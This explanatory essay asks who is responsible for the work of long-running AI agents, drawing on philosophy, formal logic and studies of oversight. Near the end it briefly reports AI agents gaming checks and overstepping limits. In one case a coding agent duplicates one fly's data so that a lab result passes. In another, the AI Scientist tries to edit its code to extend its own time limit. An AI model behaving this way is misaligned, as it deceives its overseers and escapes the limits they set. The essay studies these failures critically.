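# Who answers for the work of long-running AI agents? Oversight, ownership and the cost of unowned results

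## What does it mean to own the outcome of an agent's work?

An AI agent is an AI system that works over many steps towards a goal someone gives it, using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a code editor. It picks the steps, carries them out and adjusts to the results. Companies use agents to write software, deal with customers, monitor computer systems and draft documents. A long-running agent works for hours, days or weeks, or runs permanently, without a person approving each step.

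Someone needs to check an agent's work, explain it to the people it affects and have it corrected when it is wrong. These duties usually come with the job when an employee does the work, but when an agent does it, nobody has them unless the organisation assigns them. That can easily be forgotten, because the agent keeps working either way.

Calling an agent autonomous makes it easier to forget the people responsible for its work. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) point out that computer scientists and moral philosophers mean different things by the word. To a computer scientist, an autonomous system carries out operations without a prompt at each step. To a philosopher in the tradition of Kant, an autonomous being gives itself moral law and acts on principles it has thought over and endorsed. Medsker and Virmani hold that no current AI system is autonomous in the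 second sense. They worry that when something fails, people treat "autonomous" as a full explanation and overlook whoever chose the agent's goal, permissions and training.

### Three senses of "long-running"

Engineers use "long-running" loosely. *Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026) sorts the uses into long-horizon reasoning, long-running execution and persistent agency. In long-horizon reasoning, the agent has to plan and carry out many steps that depend on one another, and recover from a mistake it made ten steps earlier. In long-running execution, a process such as a coding job or a round-the-clock monitoring service may run for days and call the underlying model thousands of times, even if each piece of work is small. Persistent agency means that the agent continues beyond any single task, keeps a memory and learns what its users prefer. In Project Vend, for instance, the AI company Anthropic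 had its Claude model run an office vending business for a month, setting prices, managing stock and talking to suppliers.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once and starts each session with no memory of earlier ones, so engineers keep the plan and the record of progress outside the model. The simplest arrangement Osmani describes is a short script that practitioners call the Ralph loop. The script picks the next unfinished task from a list, assembles a prompt from the task and some stored notes, calls the agent, runs tests, records what happened, marks the task as done, failed or blocked, and starts again. No step needs the person who started the loop, so the work continues as long as tasks remain on the list and somebody's account pays for the model.

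The three senses overlap in practice, as Osmani says, but each makes ownership harder in a different way. A long task takes a lot of work to check. Nobody can watch a process continuously for days, and a persistent agent may still be running after the person who set it up has left their job.

### How long agents can work alone

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure and explains it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR first estimates how long each task in a collection takes a human expert, mostly by paying experts to attempt it. It then runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success, p, from the human time, t:

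p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(b · log t − a))

The agent's results determine a and b. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p equals one half, so log t = a/b.

By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports these findings from coverage of METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

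The time horizon is measured in human hours, so it reflects how hard a task is and doesn't directly measure how long the agent runs. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the odds on individual tasks vary widely. GPT-5, a 2025 model with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and varied on the rest. The human times in the new collection are also mostly estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

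Everyday work is messier than METR's tasks, which are mostly self-contained and have clear criteria for success. OpenAI tracks how often its coding agents finish its own researchers' tasks without human intervention, and published the results in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October the agents finished on their own an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%.

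The tasks that agents can complete are much shorter under a stricter standard of reliability. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from inside OpenAI and Google to calculate the length of real task that agents complete 80% of the time. Faisal reports the result as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine at Google. That is one commentator's calculation, but a test at the research group Epoch AI is consistent with it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of capabilities, on real tasks from the group's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. So although an agent may well complete a week's worth of work, somebody still has to check whether it did.

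### Causing, answering and owning

Suppose an agent publishes a wrong price and a customer loses money. The causes of the loss include the agent's action, the instructions someone wrote for it, the permission to publish and the training of the model. Medsker and Virmani observe that no single actor controls all the causes in a case like this, so tracing them will not by itself show who should deal with the result.

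A person is responsible for an outcome when others can fairly blame or credit them for it, which normally requires a duty, some control and some chance of knowing what would happen. When something goes wrong and nobody meets those conditions, philosophers call it a responsibility gap, and they disagree about whether agents create such gaps. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. A party can be liable without being to blame, as when an employer pays for an employee's mistake.

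The most useful definition of accountability comes from public administration. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) is about the institutions of the European Union, but its definition also fits companies fairly well. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is whoever the actor must answer to, such as a superior, a journalist, a court or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens insists on the possibility of consequences because without it the actor is only providing information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because some forums, such as ombudsmen, often have no formal power to punish but still get problems fixed.

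By this standard, a complete log of an agent's actions does not amount to accountability. Bovens says much the same of open government: transparency provides material, but a specific forum still has to examine it. It is also hard to see how the agent could be the actor. It can explain itself on request and answer questions about its explanation, but it has no post, savings or reputation to lose, and if the company shuts it down, the company bears the loss. In Bovens's account the actor is always a person or an organisation, and current agents give no reason to change that.

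The owner of an outcome must make sure the result is good, answer for it and have it repaired if necessary. This includes accountability but is broader. Accountability, in Bovens's sense, mostly concerns what somebody has already done, though the prospect of it also makes people careful. An owner also has to act before anything goes wrong or anyone asks. The owner need not make the repairs personally but needs the authority to get them made, and may not have it. *When an agent owns the work, who is responsible?*, an article about a talk by two consultants who build agents, suggests that responsibility for an agent working across several departments will probably fall to the chief information officer, who does not run those departments and cannot directly change what they do.

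That title uses "own" in a looser sense common in the industry. Osmani likewise writes that an agent running for ten hours "can own an entire feature" of a program. Owning here means doing the work from start to finish, which agents increasingly do. It doesn't specify who will deal with the feature when it breaks.

### From builder to recipient

Several parties stand between the making of a model and the person affected by its output. One person can fill more than one of these roles, and in a small firm often does.

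| Party | What they can usually see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Builder: makes the model or the agent software | How the model behaves in tests and in general use | The model or software, for all customers at once |
| Deployer: the organisation that puts the agent to use | Its own business, budget and staff | The agent's access to systems, who looks after it, whether to use it at all |
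| Operator: sets up a particular agent and gives it its goal | The instructions and, where one exists, the log of actions | The goal, the sources, the schedule; can stop the agent |
| Reviewer: examines output before it takes effect | The piece of work in front of them, seldom the steps behind it | Whether that piece goes through |
| Recipient: has to deal with the result | The result only | Little; can complain, work around it or refuse it |

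The people in this chain who can spot an error may not be the ones who can fix it. A customer may know that a page is wrong but be unable to correct it, while the builder could alter the model but doesn't know what the page should contain. The operator is the best placed of the five to do both, provided the set-up keeps a usable record. Osmani treats such a record almost as part of the definition of an agent. In Osmani's view, if nobody can reconstruct the last 24 hours of activity from stored data, the company has only a script that calls a language model.

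Michael McCullough, one of the consultants in *When an agent owns the work, who is responsible?*, says that handing work to an agent creates two new jobs. The operator has to specify the result in enough detail for the agent to produce it, and the reviewer has to check what the agent delivers. McCullough finds that many companies do neither well. The people who know what a good result looks like and the people who know how to get one out of an agent are often on different teams, each waiting for the other to act. At OpenAI, which uses its own agents heavily, people still do both jobs. Its researchers set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). Elsewhere there may be no reviewer. Osmani describes agents that act on events as they arrive, sorting an inbox or moderating content, and run unsupervised for long stretches.

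### An invented example: the help pages

In this invented example, a company sells booking software to hotels and has 400 help pages. In January a technical writer in the support team sets up an agent to keep the pages current. Every night the agent reads the developers' notes on new releases, rewrites the affected pages and publishes them. On Fridays the writer reads a sample of the changed pages. A "report a problem" link on each page sends messages to a mailbox that only the writer opens. The arrangement works, and the rest of the team stops thinking about it.

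In May the writer moves to another department. The manager hands the writer's open cases to colleagues but doesn't reassign the agent, because nobody thinks of it as part of the writer's work. It runs under a general company account and keeps publishing. In July the finance team shortens the refund period for cancelled subscriptions from 30 days to 14 and announces the change in a memo. The agent reads release notes but not memos, so the help page still lists 30 days. A customer cancels, asks for a refund on day 20, and is refused.

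Setting the goal was the writer's job. The instruction to follow the release notes made sense in January, but by July it needs changing, and that is no longer anyone's job. The Friday checks ended in May. Complaints go to a mailbox that nobody opens, and when the customer phones, a support worker can apologise but cannot explain where the 30 days came from. The support worker corrects the page by hand, but two weeks later a new release affects the same page, and the agent, working from its stored notes, puts the 30 days back. The IT department could stop the agent by closing the account it uses, but other programs use that account too, and nobody in IT knows that the agent exists.

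Someone in the company could still do each of these things, but it is no longer anyone's duty. People could argue about whether the writer should have handed the agent over or the manager should have asked, and the company may be liable to the customer. If the customer demands an explanation, the company is the actor in Bovens's sense, but nobody there can give one. A better model might not have helped, because the refund page would still have been wrong even if the agent had written every page perfectly from the sources it had.

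### Pull requests and slop

The routine for changing code in software projects makes some of these roles visible. A project keeps its code and a history of every change in a shared store. To change the code, someone submits a pull request, a proposed change that others can compare line by line with the existing version. A reviewer reads it and may ask for revisions. A maintainer, who looks after the project, then merges the change into it or rejects the change. Agents can follow the same process. According to Osmani, each agent in the coding tool Cursor works in its own isolated copy of the code and submits its changes through a pull request. In public projects, anyone can look up who proposed a change, who approved it and what happened to it later, which is why most measurements of agents' work come from software. Help pages and market reports rarely leave such a public record, and findings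 about code may not apply to them.

Slop is low-quality AI output that someone passes on without anyone having checked that it is right or useful. If a writer researches a help page carefully and gets a detail wrong, the page is not slop. The writer has made an ordinary mistake and can probably explain how it happened. An unchecked page that turns out to be good is not slop either, but its readers cannot know that it is good until they check it themselves.

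## Can an agent do harm for which nobody is responsible?

In the help-pages example, a customer lost a refund and nobody at the company could explain why. Some philosophers think that, because of AI, nobody is responsible in a growing number of such cases. Others think that saying nobody is responsible is nearly always an excuse. The dispute began with governments, before AI agents existed.

### Many hands

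Many officials contribute to a government's decisions in many ways, so it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson (1980) calls this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole. Thompson thinks both responses distort the idea of responsibility, because the person at the top may have had no way to prevent the outcome, and blaming the whole organisation treats its careless and careful members alike.

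Thompson would rather ask whether something each individual did, or failed to do, helped to cause the outcome, and whether that person acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Thompson notes in *The Problem of Many Hands* (2004) that a wide range of moral theories share these criteria.

Officials offer excuses on both questions, and Thompson accepts few of them. Thompson's *Designing Responsibility* (2017) examines the excuse that someone else would have done the same thing anyway. If that excused one person, it would excuse all the others too, and nobody would be responsible. Ignorance is an excuse only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive who did not foresee a subordinate's particular mistake is still responsible if mistakes of that kind were likely, as when a company rewards its staff for finishing fast and someone skips a safety check.

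Anyone could have predicted that a program publishing unread pages every night would eventually publish a wrong one, even though the manager in the help-pages example could not have known in May that the refund page would be wrong in July.

Thompson also advises describing the outcome narrowly. It may be impossible to say who caused the environmental damage of an oil spill, yet fairly easy to say who skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. Likewise, a customer's loss of money has many causes, but the fact that nobody took over the agent in May can be traced to the manager and perhaps the writer.

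Even so, Thompson concedes that an organisation can do far more damage than its members' individual faults account for. He proposes putting particular people in charge of watching how the organisation works and correcting its structure, so that if it fails again, everyone knows who should have acted.

### The same problem in computing

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that society was losing accountability by handing important functions to computers. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that injured and killed patients. She described four barriers to accountability, which Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), a group that includes Nissenbaum, have since restated:

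- Many hands: many people contribute to a computer system, so it is hard to attribute an outcome to any of them.
- Bugs: developers can shrug off responsibility by suggesting that errors in software are unavoidable.
- The computer as scapegoat: people blame the computer as if it were a moral actor.
- Ownership without liability: companies own software but do not have to answer for the harm it does.

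All of these apply to agents. Calling an agent "autonomous" and saying no more, as Medsker and Virmani complain people do, makes the computer a scapegoat. The excuse about bugs is somewhat stronger now, because nobody knows how to build a language model that never makes mistakes. But a company that knows its agent will make mistakes has more reason to check the output.

Nissenbaum's barriers make a responsible person harder to find or easier to let off. They don't show that nobody is responsible, which is a stronger claim that came eight years later.

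### Matthias and the learning machine

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the widely accepted condition that we can fairly hold someone responsible only if they had control. Having control means knowing the relevant facts and being able to use those facts to choose between alternatives.

Matthias says the operating manual for an ordinary machine transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. The manual describes what the machine will do, and an operator who then switches the machine on accepts responsibility for the consequences. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. We blame only the user if they burn the house down with a normal candle, but we blame the maker if the candle explodes.

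This arrangement fails when a machine learns while in use, because the machine changes the rules it acts by after it leaves the factory, and no manual can list what it will do. The operator could never predict its behaviour in a given situation, and now the manufacturer can't either. Neither has enough control for us to blame them justly. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer can say that the lift had altered its own settings since installation. Another example is a program that looks for lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. Its makers have tuned it to avoid missing a cancer, so it sometimes frightens healthy people. Matthias rejects the suggestion that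 an expert could check every diagnosis, because if experts were available, nobody would need the program. Similarly, if a company runs an agent overnight so that no one has to stay up, having someone watch it would defeat the purpose.

The notes that today's agents store and the material they read change what they do, so an operator cannot predict each step. Matthias's premise therefore holds fairly well for these agents, even though they do not usually retrain their models as they work.

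The weak point is the inference from "nobody could predict this behaviour" to "nobody is to blame for it". It fails on Thompson's account of negligence, because a person can be at fault for ignoring a likely kind of mistake without knowing which one will occur. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. But he treats that as a separate matter, and adds that there may have been no safer system to choose.

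Matthias also accepts that some losses are nobody's fault even without learning machines. Suppose a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is responsible, and society covers the loss through taxes or insurance. He worries that learning machines will make such cases common.

### Four gaps instead of one

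"Responsibility" has several meanings, so somebody may be responsible for a harm in one sense while nobody is in another. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four such gaps and argue that Matthias dealt with only one, the gap in culpability.

| Gap | What is missing | In the help-pages example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom others can fairly blame, given what that person intended, knew or controlled | Probably no gap, since the manager could have foreseen trouble |
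| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their reasons and actions to others | Open: the support worker cannot say where the 30 days came from |
| Public accountability | Public officials who can explain their actions to a public forum | Does not arise in a private company, but would in a benefits office |
| Active responsibility | People who know that they have a duty to prevent harm, and are able and motivated to do so | Open since May: nobody thinks of the pages as theirs to keep right |

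An agent without an owner always creates a gap in active responsibility, and a gap in moral accountability usually follows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci trace failures of explanation partly to opaque algorithms, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient how an AI system reached a diagnosis. The refund page failure was less technical. The agent's instructions and stored notes would have shown where the figure came from, but nobody knew there was an agent to ask about.

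Culpability is harder to judge. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a self-driving car whose behaviour depends on the driver, the carmaker, two software companies, data from other drivers, a standards agency and a traffic regulator. If the car crashes, each of them might have done something wrong and still have a legitimate excuse, because none could reasonably have predicted the crash. They add that bureaucracies produced such gaps in culpability long before machines could learn. Their main worry is that people who can count on an excuse have less reason to be careful.

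### The case against a gap

The strongest reply to Matthias is that a person is responsible for the decision to use the machine. Whoever sets an unpredictable agent to work knows that it is unpredictable and has ordinary control over that choice. If the risk was unreasonable, that person is to blame for taking it. If the risk was reasonable and the person took proper care, nobody did anything wrong and the harm was bad luck, like the loss of the vehicle on Mars. Neither case leaves a harm for which somebody should be blamed but nobody can be.

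Other critics accept that gaps may occur but question how much they matter. The survey in *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) attributes to the philosopher Königs the view that existing institutions can absorb the remaining uncertainty. For example, an insurer can pay a victim without establishing who was at fault. Tigard, whose 2021 paper is titled *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, develops a forward-looking idea of corrective responsibility. On a view like that, who should put things right matters more than who deserves blame.

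Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, goes further and calls the responsibility gap a mirage. Sarma argues that a system can answer to norms only if it treats some boundaries as beyond any trade-off and can stop when it is about to cross one. Training on human feedback compresses every value into a single score, and the resulting model produces whatever scores highest, even if that means crossing a boundary. Sarma concludes that such a system is an instrument that can bear no responsibility, so all of it stays with people. Designers answer for the architecture, deployers for the setting in which they use the system and the pressure they put on staff, and operators for checking the output.

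Someone can doubt this account of language models and still agree that a machine cannot be accountable, if only because it has nothing to lose. But Matthias argued that the people lack control, not that the machine takes over some of their responsibility. If the people have a good excuse and the machine can bear no responsibility, nobody is responsible. Sarma reaches the opposite conclusion only by assuming that there is always a full amount of responsibility for someone to bear.

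The argument from the decision to use the machine needs no such assumption, and it seems right for most agents in companies. It is harder to apply in a few cases. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then causes harm. The owner may have been reckless, but can no longer explain or repair anything. Leibo and colleagues compare the agent to a merchant ship with a distant owner. A court can seize and sell such a ship to satisfy a claim, and they propose a limited legal personhood that would let courts seize an agent's funds for the same purpose.

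Even where the critics are right about blame, part of the problem remains. Insurance might refund the customer, but it wouldn't correct the help page. That would fall to whoever had corrective responsibility, if anybody did.

### Nobody could, or nobody had to

Writers on AI often confuse the claim that nobody can be responsible with the claim that nobody was assigned responsibility. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) defines a responsibility gap as a condition in which no human can appropriately answer for what an AI system does. For engineering purposes, it then treats the gap as a set of risks such as incomplete, ambiguous or untraceable responsibilities. Most of these risks don't fit the definition, because a manager could quickly remove them by writing down who does what.

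A practical test is to imagine that the company had named a competent owner in advance, with ordinary powers and a reasonable amount of time. If that person would have prevented the harm, or could have explained and repaired it, the problem was that the company had not assigned an owner. The refund page is not a true responsibility gap, because a named owner who read the finance team's memos would have caught the error in July.

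An agent can do harm for which it would be unfair to blame its owner, such as by making a single bizarre mistake that no sensible check would have caught. The owner could still apologise, trace the cause and fix the result. So even when Matthias is right that nobody is culpable, assigning an owner closes the gaps in explanation and active responsibility.

The two conditions also reinforce each other. By July nobody at the company knew about the agent, so nobody had the knowledge and control that blame requires. That ignorance resulted from a failure to assign the work in May, which a review of July alone would not uncover.

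Mao and colleagues offer a method for finding such failures before anyone builds the system. Analysts compare what the software does with the roles people play, look for places where nobody would be responsible, and write a requirement for each. In a user study, experts rated the resulting documents above those from a standard method on six of seven measures of quality. Most participants were students, and no company has yet tried the method on a real project.

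### Exact definitions

Logicians have made these ideas precise enough to check. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) considers a group of participants, human or artificial, who each act once in a fixed order, knowing what the earlier ones did. A formula, γ, defines which combinations of actions are acceptable.

A participant is responsible for an outcome if two things hold. The outcome violates γ, and the participant had an action available that would have guaranteed an acceptable outcome, given what the earlier participants had done and no matter what the later ones did. In symbols, participant i of n is responsible when

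¬γ ∧ ∃vᵢ ∀vᵢ₊₁ … ∀vₙ γ

where v stands for a participant's choice. The left-hand part says that things went wrong. The rest says that i could have made a choice after which every choice by the others would have been fine.

A procedure is gap-free if at least one participant is responsible whenever things go wrong, and diffusion-free if there is never more than one. Diffusion gives victims more people to blame, but Jiang and Naumov point out that it also encourages each party to blame another or leave the problem to someone else.

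The order in which agents act can determine whether anyone is responsible. In one of their examples, a dance team must send a woman and a man in matching colours to an opening ceremony. Ann, Bob and Charles each own red, white and blue costumes. If they choose without consulting each other, nobody can guarantee a match, so there is a responsibility gap if they turn up in three different colours. If Bob and Charles choose first and Ann last, she can always match one of them, and she alone is responsible for a failure.

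### A chain of three

Suppose one person configures an agent, the agent does some work, and a second person approves or blocks the result. If the agent makes a mistake, who is responsible depends on what each of them could have prevented.

| What went wrong | Responsible by the definition | People among them |
|---|---|---|
| Harm needed a risky set-up, an error by the agent and the reviewer's approval, and all three occurred | Configurer, agent and reviewer | Two |
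| No set-up was safe; the agent erred and the reviewer approved | Agent and reviewer | The reviewer |
| No set-up was safe; the agent erred and its action took effect before the review | Agent | None |
| Success needed correct work from the agent and the reviewer's approval; the agent erred | Nobody | None |

In the first case, each of the three could have prevented the harm alone, so responsibility is diffused among them. In the third, only the agent could have prevented it. There is no responsibility gap in that case under the definition, which treats artificial participants like any others. Jiang and Naumov remark that an artificial agent's responsibility should, for now, probably pass to its owner and manufacturer. If the agent has no owner and its manufacturer has a good excuse, the result is the responsibility gap that Matthias described.

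In the last case, nobody is responsible even if machines can bear responsibility. An example would be a safety notice that must reach customers by Friday. The agent writes an incorrect notice, and the reviewer can't get a correct one to customers in time by either approving or blocking it. The agent couldn't have guaranteed success either, because the reviewer might have blocked a correct notice.

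The table leaves out the choice not to run the agent at all. Adding it makes the configurer responsible in the second and third cases, because leaving the agent off would have prevented the harm. This is a formal version of the argument from the decision to use the machine. In the safety notice case, leaving the agent off would not have got the notice out either, so the configurer becomes responsible only if there was another sure way to do that, such as writing and sending it by hand. Those who deny the gap therefore have a stronger case when an agent does something harmful than when it fails to do something that somebody needed.

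These results don't account for what a reviewer could reasonably notice. Under them, a reviewer with ten seconds per item and a "block" button is responsible for whatever gets through, although a fair-minded observer might call that reviewer a moral crumple zone, meaning a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over.

A chain of three is easy to check by hand, but a long chain is not. Jiang and Naumov prove that deciding whether a procedure is diffusion-free is Π₂-complete and that deciding whether it is gap-free is Π₃-complete. Checking for both properties at once is only Π₂-complete, which is easier than checking for gaps alone. Under standard assumptions in computer science, no efficient general method exists for any of these problems. A company with hundreds of agents passing work to one another therefore cannot count on a program to find every gap, though it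 can keep its chains short.

### Responsibility for the gap itself

If a conference assigns a paper to a reviewer who never reads it, the reviewer is responsible. If the chair never assigned a reviewer, no reviewer is at fault, but the chair is responsible for that gap. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, use this example to explain second-order responsibility, or responsibility for a gap. If the chair falls ill and the conference appoints no replacement, there is a second-order gap as well.

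The formal definition applies the earlier one to the responsibility gap instead of the harm. A participant is second-order responsible if nobody is responsible for the harm and the participant could have acted in a way that guaranteed there would be no such gap. Jiang and Naumov illustrate this with two factories that each hold 20 kg of a pollutant, when 15 kg is enough to kill the fish in a river. Factory A decides first. If A dumps its waste, the fish die whatever B does, but A could not have guaranteed their survival, since B might have dumped instead. Nobody is therefore responsible in the ordinary sense. If A had held back, B could have saved the fish by holding back too and would have been responsible for any deaths, so A is responsible for the gap.

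This is the most exact description of what happened to the help pages. In July nobody had the duty to check the refund period. The manager could have given somebody that duty in May, and that person would then have been accountable for any later failure. The manager may have had no part in the error itself, but is still responsible for leaving nobody accountable for it.

Jiang and Naumov prove that in a chain of n participants the gap of order n is always empty. As long as a good outcome was possible, some participant is responsible at some level, though that participant may be a machine. In the safety notice case, the agent is the one that could have avoided the gap, by writing a correct notice and leaving the outcome to the reviewer. A company that wants a person to be responsible therefore has to make sure that people hold the right powers.

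### Must one person decide everything?

An older result seems to suggest that avoiding gaps requires a dictator. Braham and van Hees (2018) studied panels whose members judge options by several criteria at the same time. Such panels can reach decisions that no member wanted. For example, three people on a hiring panel might each think a candidate fails on a different criterion. On each criterion, two of the three then find the candidate acceptable, so the panel hires someone whom every member would have turned down.

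A panel member can almost never guarantee that the panel will reject a candidate. As Jiang and Naumov explain, Braham and van Hees therefore use a weaker test, under which a member is responsible if they did not take the most effective action to prevent the outcome. They also define fragmentation, in which different members are responsible for different aspects of the outcome. They prove that a procedure of this kind with neither responsibility gaps nor fragmentation must be a dictatorship, in which one member determines the decision.

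Agents' work mostly passes from one party to the next, unlike a panel vote, and the requirement is milder in that setting. Naumov and Tao found that when participants can see everything that has happened, the procedures without gaps are exactly those they call elected dictatorships. On every path through such a procedure, one participant can, at some step, settle the outcome either way. This participant can differ from path to path, and the others may do most of the work. Ann is in this position when she chooses her costume last. For an agent, it would be enough that at some point before the work takes effect, a person can secure a good result as well as stop a bad one, which takes more than the power to reject work.

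### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga claim that beyond a certain level of autonomy, no way of sharing out responsibility among individuals can be legitimate. They model people and AI agents who influence one another, and give each participant a share of responsibility for each type of outcome. Four axioms state what a legitimate division must satisfy:

- Attributability: only participants whose actions affect the outcome can have a share.
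- Foreseeability Bound: nobody's share can exceed the probability of the outcome, given that participant's action and what they knew.
- Non-Vacuity: at least one participant has a share above some fixed minimum.
- Completeness: the shares add up to one.

The theorem applies only if there is a mixed cycle, a loop of influence that includes at least one person and one AI agent. A supervisor and an agent form such a loop when each responds to the other. The AI agents in the loop must also have enough compound autonomy, which is the product of two numbers between zero and one: how often the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. The theorem also assumes that each AI agent's behaviour is a blend of a human-aligned part and an autonomous part, that participants can foresee an outcome if and only if they can affect it, and that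 the feedback in the loop settles into a single stable state.

Let n be the number of participants in the smallest mixed cycle and Λ the lowest compound autonomy among the AI agents in such cycles. The theorem says that no division of responsibility satisfies all four axioms when

Λ > 1 − 1/n

In the proof, the loop produces some type of outcome that only its members affect, so by Attributability only they can have a share of the responsibility. Each member would have to predict an autonomous agent to foresee that outcome, which caps each member's foresight, and therefore their share, at 1 − Λ. So the n members' shares total at most n(1 − Λ). Completeness requires a total of one, which is impossible when n(1 − Λ) is below one. With three members and a Λ of 0.7, for instance, the total is at most 0.9, leaving at least a tenth of the responsibility unassigned.

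The arithmetic is right, but the cap on foresight is doubtful. Tibebu and Shemtaga derive it from how little information the others have about the agent's beliefs, but an outcome can be easy to foresee without that information. Suppose an agent forms its beliefs with no human input and makes the same unapproved change on 19 nights out of 20. Its compound autonomy is 0.95, so the cap limits everyone's foresight to 5%. Yet anyone who has read the logs can predict the change each night and be right 95% of the time.

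The Foreseeability Bound is also stricter than ordinary morality. If a drunk driver has a 1% chance of killing someone on the way home and does kill someone, the axiom allows the driver at most 1% of the responsibility. Completeness then fails even without AI. Responsibility also may not come in shares of a fixed total. Thompson holds that one official can be more responsible than another without responsibility being divided this way, and under Jiang and Naumov's definition two people can each be responsible for the same harm. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves note that the impossibility disappears if groups, rather than individuals, need to have caused the outcome.

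Few real deployments seem likely to meet the conditions. In the smallest loop, with one operator and one agent, the threshold is 0.5. Because compound autonomy is a product, the agent would have to act outside what its operator would approve more than half the time, and most operators who noticed that would switch it off. Tibebu and Shemtaga work through three invented systems, and none crosses its threshold. A clinical system scores 0.175 and a group of trading agents 0.621, both against a threshold of about 0.667, while a set of government drafting tools has no mixed cycle. They also tested 3,000 randomly generated systems and confirmed that the mathematics behaves as expected, but they say this is not evidence about real systems.

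They suggest that companies can avoid the problem and keep autonomy high by not using small loops, for instance by not letting agents adapt immediately to a reviewer's response. That would be a strange way to improve accountability, because a reviewer's corrections also reach the agent through such loops.

While the technical writer checked the help pages on Fridays and could adjust the agent's instructions, the writer and the agent formed a mixed cycle. After the writer left, the agent turned release notes into help pages with no person reacting to anything in between. The theorem doesn't rule out assigning responsibility in such a system, but the company hadn't assigned it.

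## Why is it hard for people to oversee an agent that runs for days or weeks?

Even if the booking company had given its help pages an owner in May, with time set aside for the job, that person would still have had to find out what the agent did each night, judge whether it was right, and step in before a customer relied on a mistake. This is human oversight, which means supervising an agent so that people notice and correct its failures. It gets harder the longer an agent works, because of how both agents and people work.

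### A right answer by the wrong method

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists test coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on ordinary lab tasks. The team runs the agents under fixed conditions and studies the outputs and logs afterwards, rather than watching the agents work.

For one task, the lab had filmed fruit flies while a small light turned on and off, and the agent had to compare how fast they moved with and without the light. The lab's method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent's figures fell within the permitted margin, so a check of the output alone would have passed them. But the result was "numerically right but methodologically wrong". When the team went through the run, it found that the agent had duplicated one fly's data to stand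 in for all the others, and that fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

Passi and Singh call the difference between what a user asks for and what the agent does the goal-plan-execution gap. The agent turns a goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and it can go wrong at either step. They also mention the AI Scientist, a research system that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When its experiments ran past a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

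The method matters outside science too. If the help-page agent had copied the correct refund period from a competitor's website, the page would have been right only until one of the two companies changed its policy.

### What an overseer needs

According to Passi and Singh, effective oversight requires knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention. The owner of the help pages would need to know that the agent reads release notes but not memos, and to see which pages it changed and why. The owner would also need to be able to restrict what the agent publishes and to correct a wrong page before a customer acts on it.

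Intervention depends on the other three. A pause button is useless to someone who can't tell when to press it. Yet agents often come with little more than pause buttons and approval prompts, because these are easier to build than a readable account of what the agent has done. The overseer may then become a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for failures they had little control over.

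People can shape an agent's work before a run, watch it during the run, or check it afterward. Passi and Singh find limits to all three.

Auditing an agent's work afterwards means reconstructing what happened from the records, which can be long. In one study, a system of five agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to work out which two of the US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. At 240 words a minute, a person would need half an hour to read the log, and might still not learn why an agent chose a tool or changed its approach. Asking the agent to explain itself is no substitute, because such explanations are often incomplete or wrong.

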